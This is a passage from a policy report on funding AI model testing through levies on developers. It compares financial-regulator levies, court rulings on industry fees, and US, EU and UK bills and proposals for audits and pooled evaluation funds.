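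Levy funding has not protected the FCA from ministers. Its first chief executive, Martin Wheatley, resigned in 2015 after the Chancellor of the Exchequer, George Osborne, decided not to renew his contract. The government could do this without controlling the FCA's budget.

### A levy on the largest banks only

The Office of Financial Research resembles an AI institute that develops evaluation methods. It gathers data and studies risks that could spread through the financial system, but it doesn't supervise banks. Congress created it in 2010, after the financial crisis, and had the Federal Reserve fund it for two years. Since then, the largest bank holding companies have paid for it, along with any other financial company that regulators designate as a danger to the whole system. The office provides these companies with no particular service, but the argument for charging them is that their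 failure would do the most damage.

The Treasury charges each company above a certain size twice a year, at a set rate on its assets. The threshold was originally $50 billion in assets, and a 2018 law raised it to $250 billion. The law exempted banks under $100 billion immediately and most of those between $100 billion and $250 billion later. The number of companies paying fell from dozens to about a dozen.

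The change moved costs to the banks that remained, because the formula divides the office's budget among the payers in proportion to their assets. Suppose the office costs $100 million and the payers have $20 trillion in assets. A bank with $2 trillion pays $10 million. If banks with $4 trillion drop out, the same bank pays $12.5 million, and the office's income doesn't change. The largest banks can easily afford the difference, so raising a levy's threshold need not weaken the body it funds.

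A high threshold makes the jump in charges larger, though. In this example, a bank that grows from $249 billion to $251 billion in assets starts owing about $1.6 million a year. That is too little to matter to such a bank. An AI levy with a much higher rate could avoid the jump by charging only for the part above the threshold.

The 2018 law also relaxed the rules for many banks with under $250 billion in assets. Silicon Valley Bank, which had $209 billion at the end of 2022, failed in March 2023, and the government protected all its depositors because it feared that the panic would spread. In its review, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers first, but also lighter rules and weak supervision. No one has identified any harm from the lower bill for research, so the case supports setting a higher threshold for paying than for oversight.

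Charging banks didn't protect the office from budget cuts. During President Trump's first term, the Treasury cut its budget by about a quarter and its staff by about a third, which reduced what the banks paid. In 2025, Senate Republicans tried to lower its funding by law, but the ruling that saved the PCAOB also blocked this, according to The Trusted Professional, a publication for New York accountants. To avoid similar cuts, an AI institute inside the Commerce Department would need a minimum budget fixed in law for several years.

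### FINRA and the question of self-regulation

Two bodies through which brokers regulated themselves merged in 2007 to form FINRA. Almost every firm that trades securities for the public must belong to it. FINRA writes rules, examines its members and can expel them. Members pay charges based on their revenue, trading and number of employees, plus fees for services such as registration and exams.

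FINRA's revenue charge is unusually hard on medium-sized firms. Before rates began rising in 2022, a firm with $50 million in revenue paid about 0.19 percent of it, while a firm with $5 billion paid about 0.04 percent. FINRA can defend lower rates for large firms by arguing that examining a firm 100 times larger doesn't cost 100 times as much. That reasoning suits a fee for examinations better than an AI levy, because the largest developers cause much of the need for research into severe risks.

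The main criticism of FINRA is that brokers have too much influence over their own regulator. They supply nearly all its money, hold seats on its board and elect some of the people who fill them. Critics say this makes FINRA slow to adopt rules that would cost its members money, and they point to frauds it missed. A review that FINRA commissioned in 2009 found that it had received credible warnings about Allen Stanford's $7 billion fraud years before the scheme collapsed.

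FINRA's defenders reply that people from outside the industry outnumber industry members on its board, and that the SEC reviews FINRA's rules and inspects its work. Members can't stop paying without giving up their brokerage business. Some members have the opposite complaint, and argue in court that a private body has too much power over them.

Stanford's fraud is weak evidence that industry money was the problem, because the SEC also failed to stop it for years, even though Congress sets the SEC's budget and brokers have no seats on the commission. The SEC's inspector general found that examiners had suspected Stanford since 1997, but enforcement staff did little for years. Industry influence on rules is a more convincing concern than any single missed fraud, since board members vote on rules and could quietly drop one that their firms dislike.

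Some brokers also escape FINRA by giving up their membership and becoming investment advisers, whom the SEC or the states oversee instead. FINRA's membership has fallen from about 5,000 firms in 2007 to about 3,300, although mergers and closures explain part of the fall. AI developers would find it harder to avoid a levy this way if the law defined who pays by the models they train rather than by what they call their business.

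Some proposals for AI oversight take FINRA as their model. Its compulsory membership and power to expel members would be useful for AI, but giving industry seats on the board would be riskier than it is at FINRA. FINRA oversees thousands of brokerage firms, and the large and small ones often want different things. Five or six frontier developers could agree on a position far more easily, and they would have nearly all the technical knowledge on the board.

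### Steady income and growing budgets

Levies have given these bodies a fairly dependable income. When much of the US government shut down in October 2025, the PCAOB didn't need a new appropriation to pay its staff. The SEC did, and the shutdown delayed its comments on the PCAOB's budget. The PCAOB also carries any surplus forward to reduce the next year's fee.

FINRA kept its main fees unchanged from 2013 to 2021 and covered its losses from reserves that came largely from the sale of the Nasdaq stock market. It then needed several rounds of increases, which annoyed members more than small annual rises might have. A formula that tracks costs each year, like those of the PCAOB and the FCA, avoids these catch-up increases.

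People who distrust levies expect budgets to grow without limit, because the regulator spends other people's money and no legislature has to approve the spending. The FCA's costs rose from £432 million in 2013/14 to about £780 million in 2025/26, an increase of about 80 percent, while prices rose by about 40 percent. But the government also gave the FCA new duties during those years, including regulating tens of thousands of consumer lenders.

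The PCAOB's budget grew from $68 million in 2003 to nearly $400 million in 2025, though 2003 was its first year, which exaggerates the growth. From 2010 to 2025, it rose from about $183 million to $400 million. Congress votes on the SEC's budget every year, yet that budget grew almost as fast over the same period, from about $1.1 billion to $2.1 billion. The PCAOB's recent cuts show that a levy can fall quickly when the body that approves the budget wants it to.

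The large number of firms that pay these levies is harder to copy. The PCAOB and the FCA each charge thousands of firms, so losing one hardly affects their funding, whereas a levy on frontier developers would depend on a handful of companies. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that businesses that use AI should eventually contribute as well. That would make the institute less dependent on any one developer, but it would also charge hospitals and shops for risks they did little to create.

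## Court rulings on charging an industry for its oversight

A levy on a few very rich companies will probably end up in court. American and European judges have ruled on similar charges on cable television, pipeline, phone and social network companies. Companies won some of these cases because an agency had set the charge without proper authority. None of the courts ruled that a legislature can't make an industry pay for its own oversight.

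Much of the American argument is about the difference between a fee and a tax. A fee pays for something the government does for the payer, such as granting a licence, and an agency can set one if a law allows it. A tax raises money for the public's benefit, and the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. Congress can tax people according to their ability to pay, even if they get nothing in return, but an agency can't do this on its own authority. A levy for AI safety testing would look a lot like a tax, because much of the benefit would go to the public.

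### Cable television and the general fee law

In 1970 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telephone companies, began charging cable television systems 30 cents a year for each subscriber. The FCC was spending about $1.1 million a year on regulating cable and set the rate to recover all of it. The agency relied on a 1952 law that lets federal agencies charge for their services, taking into account the cost, the "value to the recipient" and public policy.

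In *National Cable Television Assn., Inc. v. United States* (1974), the US Supreme Court's majority told the FCC to reconsider the fee it charged cable companies. The FCC's work also protected the public, so a fee that recovered its full cost made the companies pay for benefits to others as well as to themselves. The majority read the 1952 law on agency fees as allowing charges only for the value the companies themselves received. Congressional committees had urged the FCC to recover all its costs from the industry, but the law didn't clearly authorise that. By reading the law narrowly, the majority avoided deciding whether Congress could have given an agency such a broad power to raise money.

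A companion case involved a charge even more like an AI levy. According to vLex's *Federal Power Commission v. New England Power Company*, the power commission charged electric utilities in proportion to their wholesale sales, and gas companies in proportion to their deliveries. Gas companies with less than $1 million in revenue paid nothing. The Supreme Court rejected this charge too, because the 1952 law allows charges for specific services to specific companies, not annual charges on a whole industry.

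The 1952 law is still in force, but CAISI could not use it to impose a levy on every large developer. It might be able to charge a developer that asks for a test of its own model, but it could not use that fee to recover the cost of research into test methods. Congress would have to pass a new law to allow that.

### Pipeline safety fees

Congress passed such a law for pipelines in 1986, requiring the Secretary of Transportation to recover the cost of federal pipeline safety programs from the companies that operate the pipelines. The Secretary charged $23.99 a mile for gas pipelines and $6.41 a mile for pipelines carrying oil and other hazardous liquids. Operators of very short pipelines paid nothing, because their fees would have been worth less than the cost of collecting them. Some companies wanted the charge to reflect how much each pipeline carried, but the Secretary kept the per-mile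 charge, which was easier to administer.

Mid-America Pipeline received a bill for $53,023.52 and argued that the fee was really a tax and that Congress had given the Secretary too little guidance on how to set it. A district judge agreed. The Los Angeles Times' *Justices Rule User Fees Are Not Taxes, Averting $22-Billion Budget Headache* reported that only about $9 million was at stake, but that the Justice Department saw the judge's decision as a threat to user fees in general.

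In *Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline Co.* (1989), the US Supreme Court unanimously upheld a charge on pipeline companies to fund federal safety oversight. The Court didn't decide whether the charge was a fee or a tax. It held that Congress can delegate the power to set either one on the same terms, as long as it gives the agency standards clear enough for a court to check whether the agency followed them.

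The pipeline law easily met this test. The Secretary could charge only pipeline operators, had to base the fees on miles, volume carried over distance, or revenue, and could spend the money only on pipeline safety. Total fees could not exceed 105 percent of what Congress had appropriated for the work that year. The US Supreme Court explained that its 1974 decisions required only that Congress say clearly when it wants an industry to pay for benefits to the public.

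The pipeline fee case is probably the closest American precedent for an AI levy. The fee paid for safety oversight, covered a whole class of companies and exempted the smallest. An AI law could base its fee on revenue or computing power instead of pipeline miles and would probably survive the same challenge. But the pipeline law capped fees at 105 percent of yearly appropriations, so they saved taxpayers money without giving the program the steadier income that an AI levy is meant to provide.

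The Constitution also requires bills for raising revenue to start in the House of Representatives. Mid-America accepted that the pipeline fee had started there, and the sponsors of an AI levy could avoid a dispute by introducing their bill in the House.

### Spending without a yearly vote

To have a steady income, an institute must be able to spend its levy without waiting for Congress every year. The Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only under an appropriation made by law. Payday lenders challenging the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) argued that Congress must therefore vote on an agency's funding periodically. The CFPB draws its money from the Federal Reserve's earnings. Its director decides how much it needs, up to an inflation-adjusted cap, which was about $734 million in 2022.

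The US Supreme Court upheld this arrangement by seven votes to two in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Association of America, Ltd* (2024). Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that an appropriation only has to identify a source of public money and the purpose for which the agency may spend it. The Constitution limits army funding to two years but sets no such limit for other purposes. Thomas also pointed to early federal agencies that needed no yearly appropriation. Customs collectors lived partly on fees, such as $2.50 for each large ship that entered port, and the Post Office covered its costs from postage.

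Congress could therefore let an AI institute keep and spend a levy for as long as the law remained in force. Such an institute might be easier to defend than the CFPB. The dissenters, Justices Samuel Alito and Neil Gorsuch, distinguished the CFPB from the early agencies partly because it has very broad powers and doesn't collect fees. An institute that only tested AI models and charged their developers would be more like the customs service.

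The CFPB won its case but then lost much of its funding. In February 2025 its acting director asked the Federal Reserve for no money for the next quarter, and in July Congress cut the cap on its funding by almost half. An AI law could prevent the first problem by fixing the size of the levy, so that the institute's director couldn't request less.

### The phone companies' fund

Another recent case concerned a compulsory fund that a private company helps to run. A pooled fund for AI audits could be run the same way. American telecommunications companies must contribute to the Universal Service Fund, which subsidises phone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Every three months the FCC divides the fund's expected costs by the companies' expected revenue, and each company pays that share of its own revenue. In early 2022 the share was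 25.2 percent, so a company that expected $100 million in revenue for the quarter owed $25.2 million. A private non-profit company estimates the costs and collects the money.

The campaign group Consumers' Research and others argued that the contributions were taxes and that Congress had to limit them with a number, such as a fixed rate or a cap. They also argued that the private company was in effect setting the amount. A federal appeals court found the combination of the two delegations unconstitutional, but the US Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025).

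The law requires the FCC to collect "sufficient" contributions. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, read that word as setting both a minimum and a maximum. She wrote that a friend who is asked to order sufficient food for five people and orders 500 pizzas hasn't followed instructions. A numeric cap, by contrast, might not restrain the FCC at all, since Congress could set it at $5 trillion and still satisfy the challengers' test.

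The majority again saw no need to decide whether the charge was a fee or a tax, a distinction Kagan called "a morass". The two are hard to tell apart when a charge benefits both those who pay it and others. Bank deposit insurance, for example, benefits the banks that pay for it, their depositors and everyone else who relies on a stable banking system.

The word "sufficient" limits how much an agency can collect only if the law also specifies what the money is for. The phone law names the groups that may benefit and allows subsidies only for services that are essential, affordable and already in wide use. An AI law that let an institute collect whatever was sufficient to "make AI safe" would be much easier to challenge in court than one that listed the tests, standards and research the levy could pay for. The US Supreme Court also expects more guidance from Congress when an agency's power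 affects the whole economy.

The majority relied on two coal cases to assess the private company's role. In 1936 the justices struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. In 1940 they upheld one that let boards of coal companies propose prices, because a government agency could approve, reject or change them. The phone fund resembles the second law because the FCC appoints the private company's directors, approves its budget and makes the final decision on the contribution rate. The FCC rarely changes the company's estimates, but the majority considered its power to do so enough.

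A private body could therefore manage a pooled fund for AI audits, estimating their cost, billing developers and paying the auditors, as long as a public agency had the final say on the levy. Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar arrangement. A law that let Google, OpenAI and Anthropic decide what their smaller rivals must pay would be too much like the 1936 law.

### California's two-thirds rule

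States have their own rules on fees, and California's matter most for AI because many frontier developers are headquartered there. In 1997 the California Supreme Court let the state charge companies that had contributed to lead pollution, including paint makers, for screening and treating children. The court counted the charge as a fee, which the legislature could pass by a simple majority.

In 2010, California voters approved Proposition 26, which made it much harder to charge an industry for its oversight. Every state charge is now a tax unless it fits one of a few exceptions, and a new tax needs a two-thirds vote in both houses of the legislature. One exception covers the reasonable cost of licences, investigations, inspections and audits. The state must prove that the charge is no higher than necessary, and that each payer's share bears a fair or reasonable relationship to the burden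 that payer creates or the benefit they receive.

A charge for auditing a particular developer would probably qualify as a fee. California would find it harder to justify charging developers for general research into test methods or for tests of foreign models. It could also have trouble making large developers pay for audits of small ones. Exempting small developers would carry less legal risk if taxpayers paid for their audits.

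Basing the fee on revenue would be risky because California would have to show that companies with more revenue create more work for the auditors. A fee based on the number of models a company releases might be easier to defend. With a two-thirds vote, the legislature could avoid having to justify the fee this way and charge companies according to their ability to pay.

### The EU's fee on large platforms

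The European Union already charges large technology companies for supervision. The Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online content, applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Their owners must pay the European Commission's costs of supervising them, which the Commission put at about €45 million for the first year.

The Commission divides its costs among the services according to their number of users, but no company pays more than 0.05 percent of its worldwide net profit for the previous year. Catenaa's *Meta, TikTok win EU court fight over tech fees* (2025) describes the fee as a 0.05 percent levy, but that is the maximum. Meta made a net profit of $23.2 billion in 2022, so it could owe at most about €11 million for 2023.

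A company that makes a loss has a ceiling of zero. Amazon lost $2.7 billion in 2022, so it owed nothing for 2023, regardless of how many Europeans used its site. Companies below their ceilings make up the difference. The table shows how this would work if supervision cost €30 million and three platforms had the same number of users.

| Platform | Share of cost by users | Ceiling | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
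| A, with a profit of €100 billion | €10 million | €50 million | €25 million |
| B, with a profit of €10 billion | €10 million | €5 million | €5 million |
| C, with a loss | €10 million | €0 | €0 |

Platform A has a third of the users but pays five-sixths of the cost. According to Catenaa, Meta and TikTok complained that the method was unfair to profitable companies in this way. A similar ceiling based on profit would work badly for AI, because frontier developers can lose billions of dollars a year while they train the models that most need testing. A ceiling set as a share of revenue would avoid this problem.

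Meta and TikTok asked the EU's General Court to annul the decisions that set their fees for 2023. They won on 10 September 2025, but only on procedural grounds, according to the press release *Digital Services Act* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025). The Commission had counted users with a method that relied on data from outside companies and attached this method to each company's decision. The judges held that the method was so essential to the fee that it belonged in a delegated act, a general rule that the European Parliament or the member states can block.

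The judges found nothing wrong with the duty to pay and temporarily kept the fees in force. The companies still have to pay (heise online, *DSA*). The judges didn't decide whether it was fair to rely on outside data (Tar and Newman, 2025, *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved*).

The Commission has up to 12 months from the day the judgments become final to correct its method and issue new decisions. The losing side had a little over two months to appeal to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. Without an appeal, the 12 months would have ended around late November 2026. With an appeal, they would not start until the higher court had ruled.

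### Writing a levy that would survive a challenge

The most important step for Congress would be to state in the law that developers must pay for work that also benefits the public, and to list that work. From the start, the list should include long investigations and research into test methods, so that the institute avoids limits like those Congress first put on the FDA's use of drug fees.

American law doesn't require a numerical cap, but one would still be worth having. The three dissenters in the phone case, Justices Gorsuch, Thomas and Alito, wanted a tax rate or perhaps a cap, and a future majority might agree with them. The cap should be close to the expected cost and rise with inflation. If the institute needed much more money to test new kinds of models, it could ask Congress to raise the cap.

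The law should also name the fee base, and the agency should publish its method of measuring it before it sends the first bills. Measuring the base is difficult. If the levy depended on AI revenue, for example, somebody would have to decide how much of Google's search revenue counts. Companies could comment on a published rule and challenge it early, before the institute came to depend on the money. The law could also require them to keep paying during a lawsuit, with a refund if they won.

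If a private body ran the fund, a public agency would need to appoint its board, approve its budget and set the levy. That would protect the fund in court but also let politicians interfere with it. Congress can't remove this risk entirely. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down the two layers of job protection that shielded PCAOB members from dismissal by the president. The law could at least require the agency to publish its reasons whenever it cut the fund's proposed budget or rejected its choice of auditor.

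## Laws, bills and proposals on charging AI developers

American lawmakers have been more willing to make AI developers hire auditors than to make them fund a public tester. Early versions of two bills would have let officials charge developers for oversight in general, but legislators later removed or reduced that power. Researchers and advocates have proposed funds and new bodies that would change who pays, who picks the tester, or both.

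### California's SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), better known as SB 1047, was the first attempt to charge developers. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Its July 2024 version would have created a state office, the Frontier Model Division, to review developers' yearly safety certifications and update the law's definitions. The division could have charged fees, but the money would have gone into a special fund that it could spend only when the legislature appropriated it. Developers would have paid instead of taxpayers, but the division's income would have been no steadier than CAISI's.

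The bill needed only a simple majority, so the legislature's lawyers apparently regarded the charge as a fee rather than a tax under Proposition 26. That view was plausible because the division mostly handled certifications from the companies being charged. It would have been harder to defend if the division had spent the money on research into test methods.

From 2028, each developer would have hired its own auditor every year, rather than being audited by the division. An earlier version required the auditor to be accredited under the division's rules, but the July version required only that the auditor follow best practices. Legislators had therefore loosened the state's control over who could audit before they changed the fees.

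In August 2024, California legislators removed the proposed Frontier Model Division from SB 1047, along with its power to charge fees. Anthropic had asked for the division's removal in a July letter, while OpenAI opposed the whole bill and wanted federal rules instead. The amended bill kept the yearly audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He said this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous.

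Newsom's objection is a good argument against using a size threshold to decide which models to test, but a much weaker one against using it to decide who pays, since money from large developers could fund tests of small models too. But by the time of the veto nobody was proposing to charge large developers for this, and SB 53, the narrower law Newsom signed a year later, requires neither audits nor fees.

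### The Great American AI Act draft

The broadest fee power in a federal text so far is in the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a House discussion draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would let Congress appropriate $100 million a year for CAISI for fiscal years 2027 to 2029. It would also let CAISI's director charge fees to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, and to independent verification organisations (IVOs), the private bodies that CAISI would license to check developers.

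The fees would go into a separate Treasury account. The director could spend them without a further vote in Congress and carry unspent fees over from year to year, which an institute needs in order to plan ahead.

The draft would cap total fees at CAISI's costs, but nearly all of CAISI's work would count towards those costs, including licensing IVOs, developing test methods, following trends in AI and evaluating foreign models. OpenAI could therefore help pay for tests of DeepSeek's models, which is the hardest cost to justify charging to American developers. But the draft avoids the mistake in the first FDA fee law, which let the agency spend fees only on the decisions that companies wanted quickly.

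The main weakness of the fee clause is that it would let the director decide whether to charge developers and, after a period for public comment, how to divide the cost among them. Because the Secretary of Commerce appoints the director, an administration that disliked AI testing could stop charging, much as the acting head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stopped asking for money in 2025. A fee formula in the law would prevent this.

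Congress might also treat the fees as a reason to withhold tax money. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the draft from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the fee power as "additional" to the $100 million a year, so the sponsors presumably wanted CAISI to have both. But unlike the FDA's fee law, the draft sets no minimum appropriation. CAISI's legal basis and its power to charge would also both expire after three years, so developers could bargain over the renewal even sooner than drug companies can.

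The draft would let CAISI pay technical experts up to the vice-president's salary and would remove a cap of 15 on special appointments at NIST, CAISI's parent agency. These changes address a hiring problem that money alone can't solve, as the FDA's unfilled posts show.

Congress's handling of CAISI's appropriation makes fees look more attractive. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Congress provided up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, even less than the $15 million budget that Sexton gives. In June, a House committee unanimously approved a separate bill by Obernolte that would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI until 2032. Obernolte called that figure "insufficient" and proposed raising it to $100 million, but withdrew his amendment, conceding that nobody could yet know how much CAISI needed. The committee's chairman also favoured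 a higher figure but put off the decision.

An authorisation only permits Congress to appropriate money, so even a $100 million authorisation might have produced much less. Lawmakers of both parties agreed that a small agency needed more money, but they postponed the question. With a fee that follows CAISI's costs, Congress would not have to guess the right sum in advance. Without a cap, though, developers could fairly complain that they might be charged any amount.

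### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026 Obernolte and Trahan introduced the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes as a stand-alone bill drawn from the larger draft. The bill leaves out most of the draft's fee power. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would charge developers only enough to cover the cost of running a register, in which each large developer would file a yearly statement naming its owners and its contacts for the government.

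The penalties for not paying are surprisingly strong for such a small fee. A large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model until it had filed its statement and paid, and it would be fined $10,000 for each day of delay. A year of fines would total $3.65 million, a small sum for the biggest companies, but a ban on operating models would stop their business. If a later Congress wanted developers to pay for testing as well, it could add the cost to this fee and collect it about as easily as the FDA collects fees from drug companies.

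As drafted, the FRONTIER Act gives the new office many duties but almost no resources. Within 180 days the Under Secretary must write rules for developers' safety frameworks and for licensing IVOs. The office must then license and oversee the IVOs, review reports of serious incidents and decide disputes over redactions. Registration fees can't pay for any of this, the bill authorises no appropriation, and CAISI has no part in it. The bill doesn't create an account for the registration fees, which would presumably go to the Treasury.

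Developers would instead choose and pay the organizations that check them. Every large developer would hire an auditor each year to check whether it follows its own safety framework. The very large ones would also hire a licensed IVO to judge whether the framework is good enough, with a report at least every six months.

| | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes fees | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue, and IVOs | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
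| What the fees can fund | Nearly all of CAISI's work | The register of developers |
| Who controls the fees | CAISI's director, without a yearly vote | Nobody in particular; the bill creates no fund |
| Tax money authorised | $100 million a year for three years | None |
| Who picks and pays the outside checkers | The developer | The developer |

The rules on payment are stricter for auditors than for IVOs. The law bars a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay must not depend on the results. The section on IVOs contains no such bans, relying instead on conflict-of-interest rules that the Under Secretary has yet to write and a requirement that each IVO show its independence from the AI industry. Yet an IVO has the harder judgement to make, and therefore more room for leniency. In bank supervision, state and federal examiners differed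 most over management, where their ratings depended most on opinion. The Under Secretary could add these bans for IVOs by regulation, but it would be safer to put them in the law.

### Which companies count as large

Both federal texts apply only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, but among those developers they would cover different companies. A start-up that earned $60 million over three years and spent $2 billion on AI would owe no fee under the June draft but would be a large developer under the FRONTIER Act. A company that earned $600 million last year and spent $900 million on AI over three years would be a large developer under the draft but not under the FRONTIER Act.

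The bill's top tier, for developers that must hire an IVO, covers those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, again over three years. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that a research venture could spend well over $10 billion before it sells anything and so escape this tier. King wants either threshold alone to place a developer in the tier.

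That seems right for paying as well as for testing. Revenue is a reasonable sign of ability to pay, but a company that has raised $10 billion from investors can afford a share of the cost of testing what it builds, even if its revenue is low.

King also criticises the rule that lets the Under Secretary raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing, the law will no longer cover some of them. A levy that used the same definition would then be paid by fewer developers, while the risks stayed the same.

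### Where the federal bill stands

The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, wanted a committee session on the bill in September and new language on containing models, in response to the attack on Hugging Face. Instead, the voluntary White House accord came in September. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that binding safeguards stalled in Congress that month and that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

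Unless both chambers pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. That would at least give them a chance to restore the fee power. King, who strongly supports the bill, thinks Congress should also invest heavily in CAISI, through this bill or another.

### State laws

An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits from 2028, the same start year as in the July version of SB 1047. Developers must pay for their own audits, but the law creates no levy for shared work. Auditors will still need reliable tests, and someone else will have to pay to develop them.

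Under California's SB 813, the state designates independent verification organizations (IVOs), developers choose whether to use one, and only those that do pay. A careful company may therefore bear a cost that a careless rival avoids, unless being checked brings some advantage. An early version of the bill, in 2025, offered one by giving certified developers a defence against some injury lawsuits. Such a reward can persuade more developers to pay voluntarily, but it also gives them more reason to look for a lenient IVO, because an easy certificate becomes more valuable.

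New York is better placed than either state to charge developers as a group. Its RAISE Act puts AI oversight in the Department of Financial Services, which already charges banks and insurers for the cost of supervising them. The department's staff know how to divide a budget among companies and bill them.

Congress may override these state laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act lists the Illinois law, SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the targets of the bill's preemption clause. The clause would bar states from imposing new substantive duties on developers in auditing, verification, transparency and incident reporting. It would save developers from paying for several audits of the same practices, which is a fair reason for a single federal rule. But a state levy to fund audits might also count as a new duty, and states could then lose the chance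 to try one even though Congress had not created a levy itself.

### Europe and Britain

The EU's AI Act of 2024 does not charge developers a supervisory fee like the one the Digital Services Act imposes on large platforms. The European AI Office can evaluate a frontier model itself or appoint independent experts, and the cost is covered by the EU's budget. The Act's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to giving outside evaluators free access to their most capable models.

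For some other AI systems, such as certain biometric tools, the provider chooses and pays a notified body under the Act, as medical device makers do. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to assess some high-risk systems itself and charge the provider. This user fee would cover the assessment of one product, not research into frontier models. The Digital Services Act's fee is a closer precedent for a levy on frontier developers.

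British taxpayers fund the AI Security Institute. Its tests are voluntary, so a fee for each test would discourage developers from submitting models. A levy that developers owe whether or not they submit a model would avoid this problem. Britain already charges financial firms this way, but Parliament would have to pass a law to impose such a levy on AI developers.

### Proposals for a shared fund

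Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund for independent assessments, financed by a fee of 0.05 percent of companies' spending on AI infrastructure. A company would pay $500,000 for every $1 billion it invested, so $200 billion of investment would raise $100 million. Capital spending is a convenient basis for the fee because listed companies publish it and it is high even when a company makes a loss.

Capital spending is also a rather poor measure of who trains frontier models. A developer that rents its computers has little of it, while a cloud company may build data centres mainly for customers who run ordinary software. Supporters can reply that the cloud company will pass the charge on to the developer in its rents. That is probably true in part, but the developer would then be paying through a company that might also be its competitor. The fund's income would also fall whenever the building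 boom slowed, even if the models already in use were as risky as before. Fixing the total in advance and using capital spending only to divide it would prevent that fall.

The Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit that works on science policy, has proposed a clearinghouse that would charge fees to companies that opt in. Its main advantage is that it could start without a compulsory charge, and so without the legal fights described above. But each developer would prefer that the others pay. A worse problem is that companies could withdraw after joining. American audit firms stopped funding their own oversight board when they disliked its plans, and AI developers might well do the same to a clearinghouse that published an embarrassing result. Multi-year contracts would help, as long as companies couldn't end them early because of a finding.

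Kalkar and colleagues' compulsory pooled fund deals with both objections, because developers would have to pay into it and would have no part in running it. Kalkar and colleagues would divide the fund into five accounts, which is useful because a busy year of new releases could otherwise use up the money for long-term research, and that research has no client to complain if it stops.

The strongest objection to a compulsory pool is that it replaces several buyers with one. Today an evaluator that falls out with Anthropic can still work for OpenAI or find a donor. Under a pool, an evaluator that fell out with the fund's managers might have no other source of work, and the managers could favour a fashionable method or a politically convenient one. Kalkar and colleagues' proposal that a public body approve the budget only partly addresses this, because a public body can be partisan. It would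 help if the fund had to publish its reasons for each award and if evaluators could still take grants from foundations. With those safeguards, the risk seems smaller than that of letting each developer pick its own evaluator.

Anthropic has said it prefers pooled or government funding, and its 2024 letter helped remove a fee-charging office from SB 1047. These positions can be consistent, because the office would also have had regulatory powers over developers, and a company can sensibly want a shared tester without wanting a new regulator. Lawmakers should not take Anthropic's stated preference as a promise to support any particular levy. Developers will care a good deal about the fee base, because it determines which of them pays most.

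### Proposals for a new examiner

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has suggested an oversight body modelled on FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator. The idea is attractive because developers' staff understand frontier models better than most officials do, and a private body can hire faster and pay more than a government agency. The objection is that a few developers, including Google, could dominate the body.

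Hassabis's supporters could point to FINRA's safeguards of SEC oversight and a board drawn mostly from outside the industry. But there is currently no federal AI regulator to provide similar oversight. Congress would have to create one or give the job to the Commerce Department. Either option would remove much of the apparent saving from using a private body, although the body could still set its own pay. A better compromise might be to let developers' experts advise the body without voting on its rules or budget.

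Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group in Washington, wants government examiners to do the testing. This would change who does the testing more than who pays for it, since either taxes or a levy could cover the examiners' salaries. Developers would no longer choose their examiners, and evidence from car inspections and bank supervision suggests that letting clients choose does more harm than having them pay.

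Critics will object that the government would struggle to hire examiners. CAISI is tiny and has had trouble keeping a director, and experts who can test a frontier model can earn far more at the company that built it. The Great American AI Act draft would partly address this by allowing higher salaries. It could also help to have officials lead each examination and hire private specialists for the parts they can't do, as Stein and colleagues suggest. The harder objection is that an administration that wanted to punish or protect a developer could pressure examiners it employs more easily than it could pressure an outside firm. Public reports would make such pressure easier to detect, but the Great American AI Act draft and the FRONTIER Act both exempt the reports that IVOs send to the government from freedom of information requests.

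### The case for letting developers choose

King, by contrast, argues that client-pays can work under the FRONTIER Act if the government licenses and polices the checkers. IVOs would compete, and no developer wants one that is known to be slow or incompetent or that charges more than its rivals. An IVO that did biased or shoddy work could lose its licence. King traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic, in which a government sets the goals for AI safety and licensed private regulators compete to meet them.

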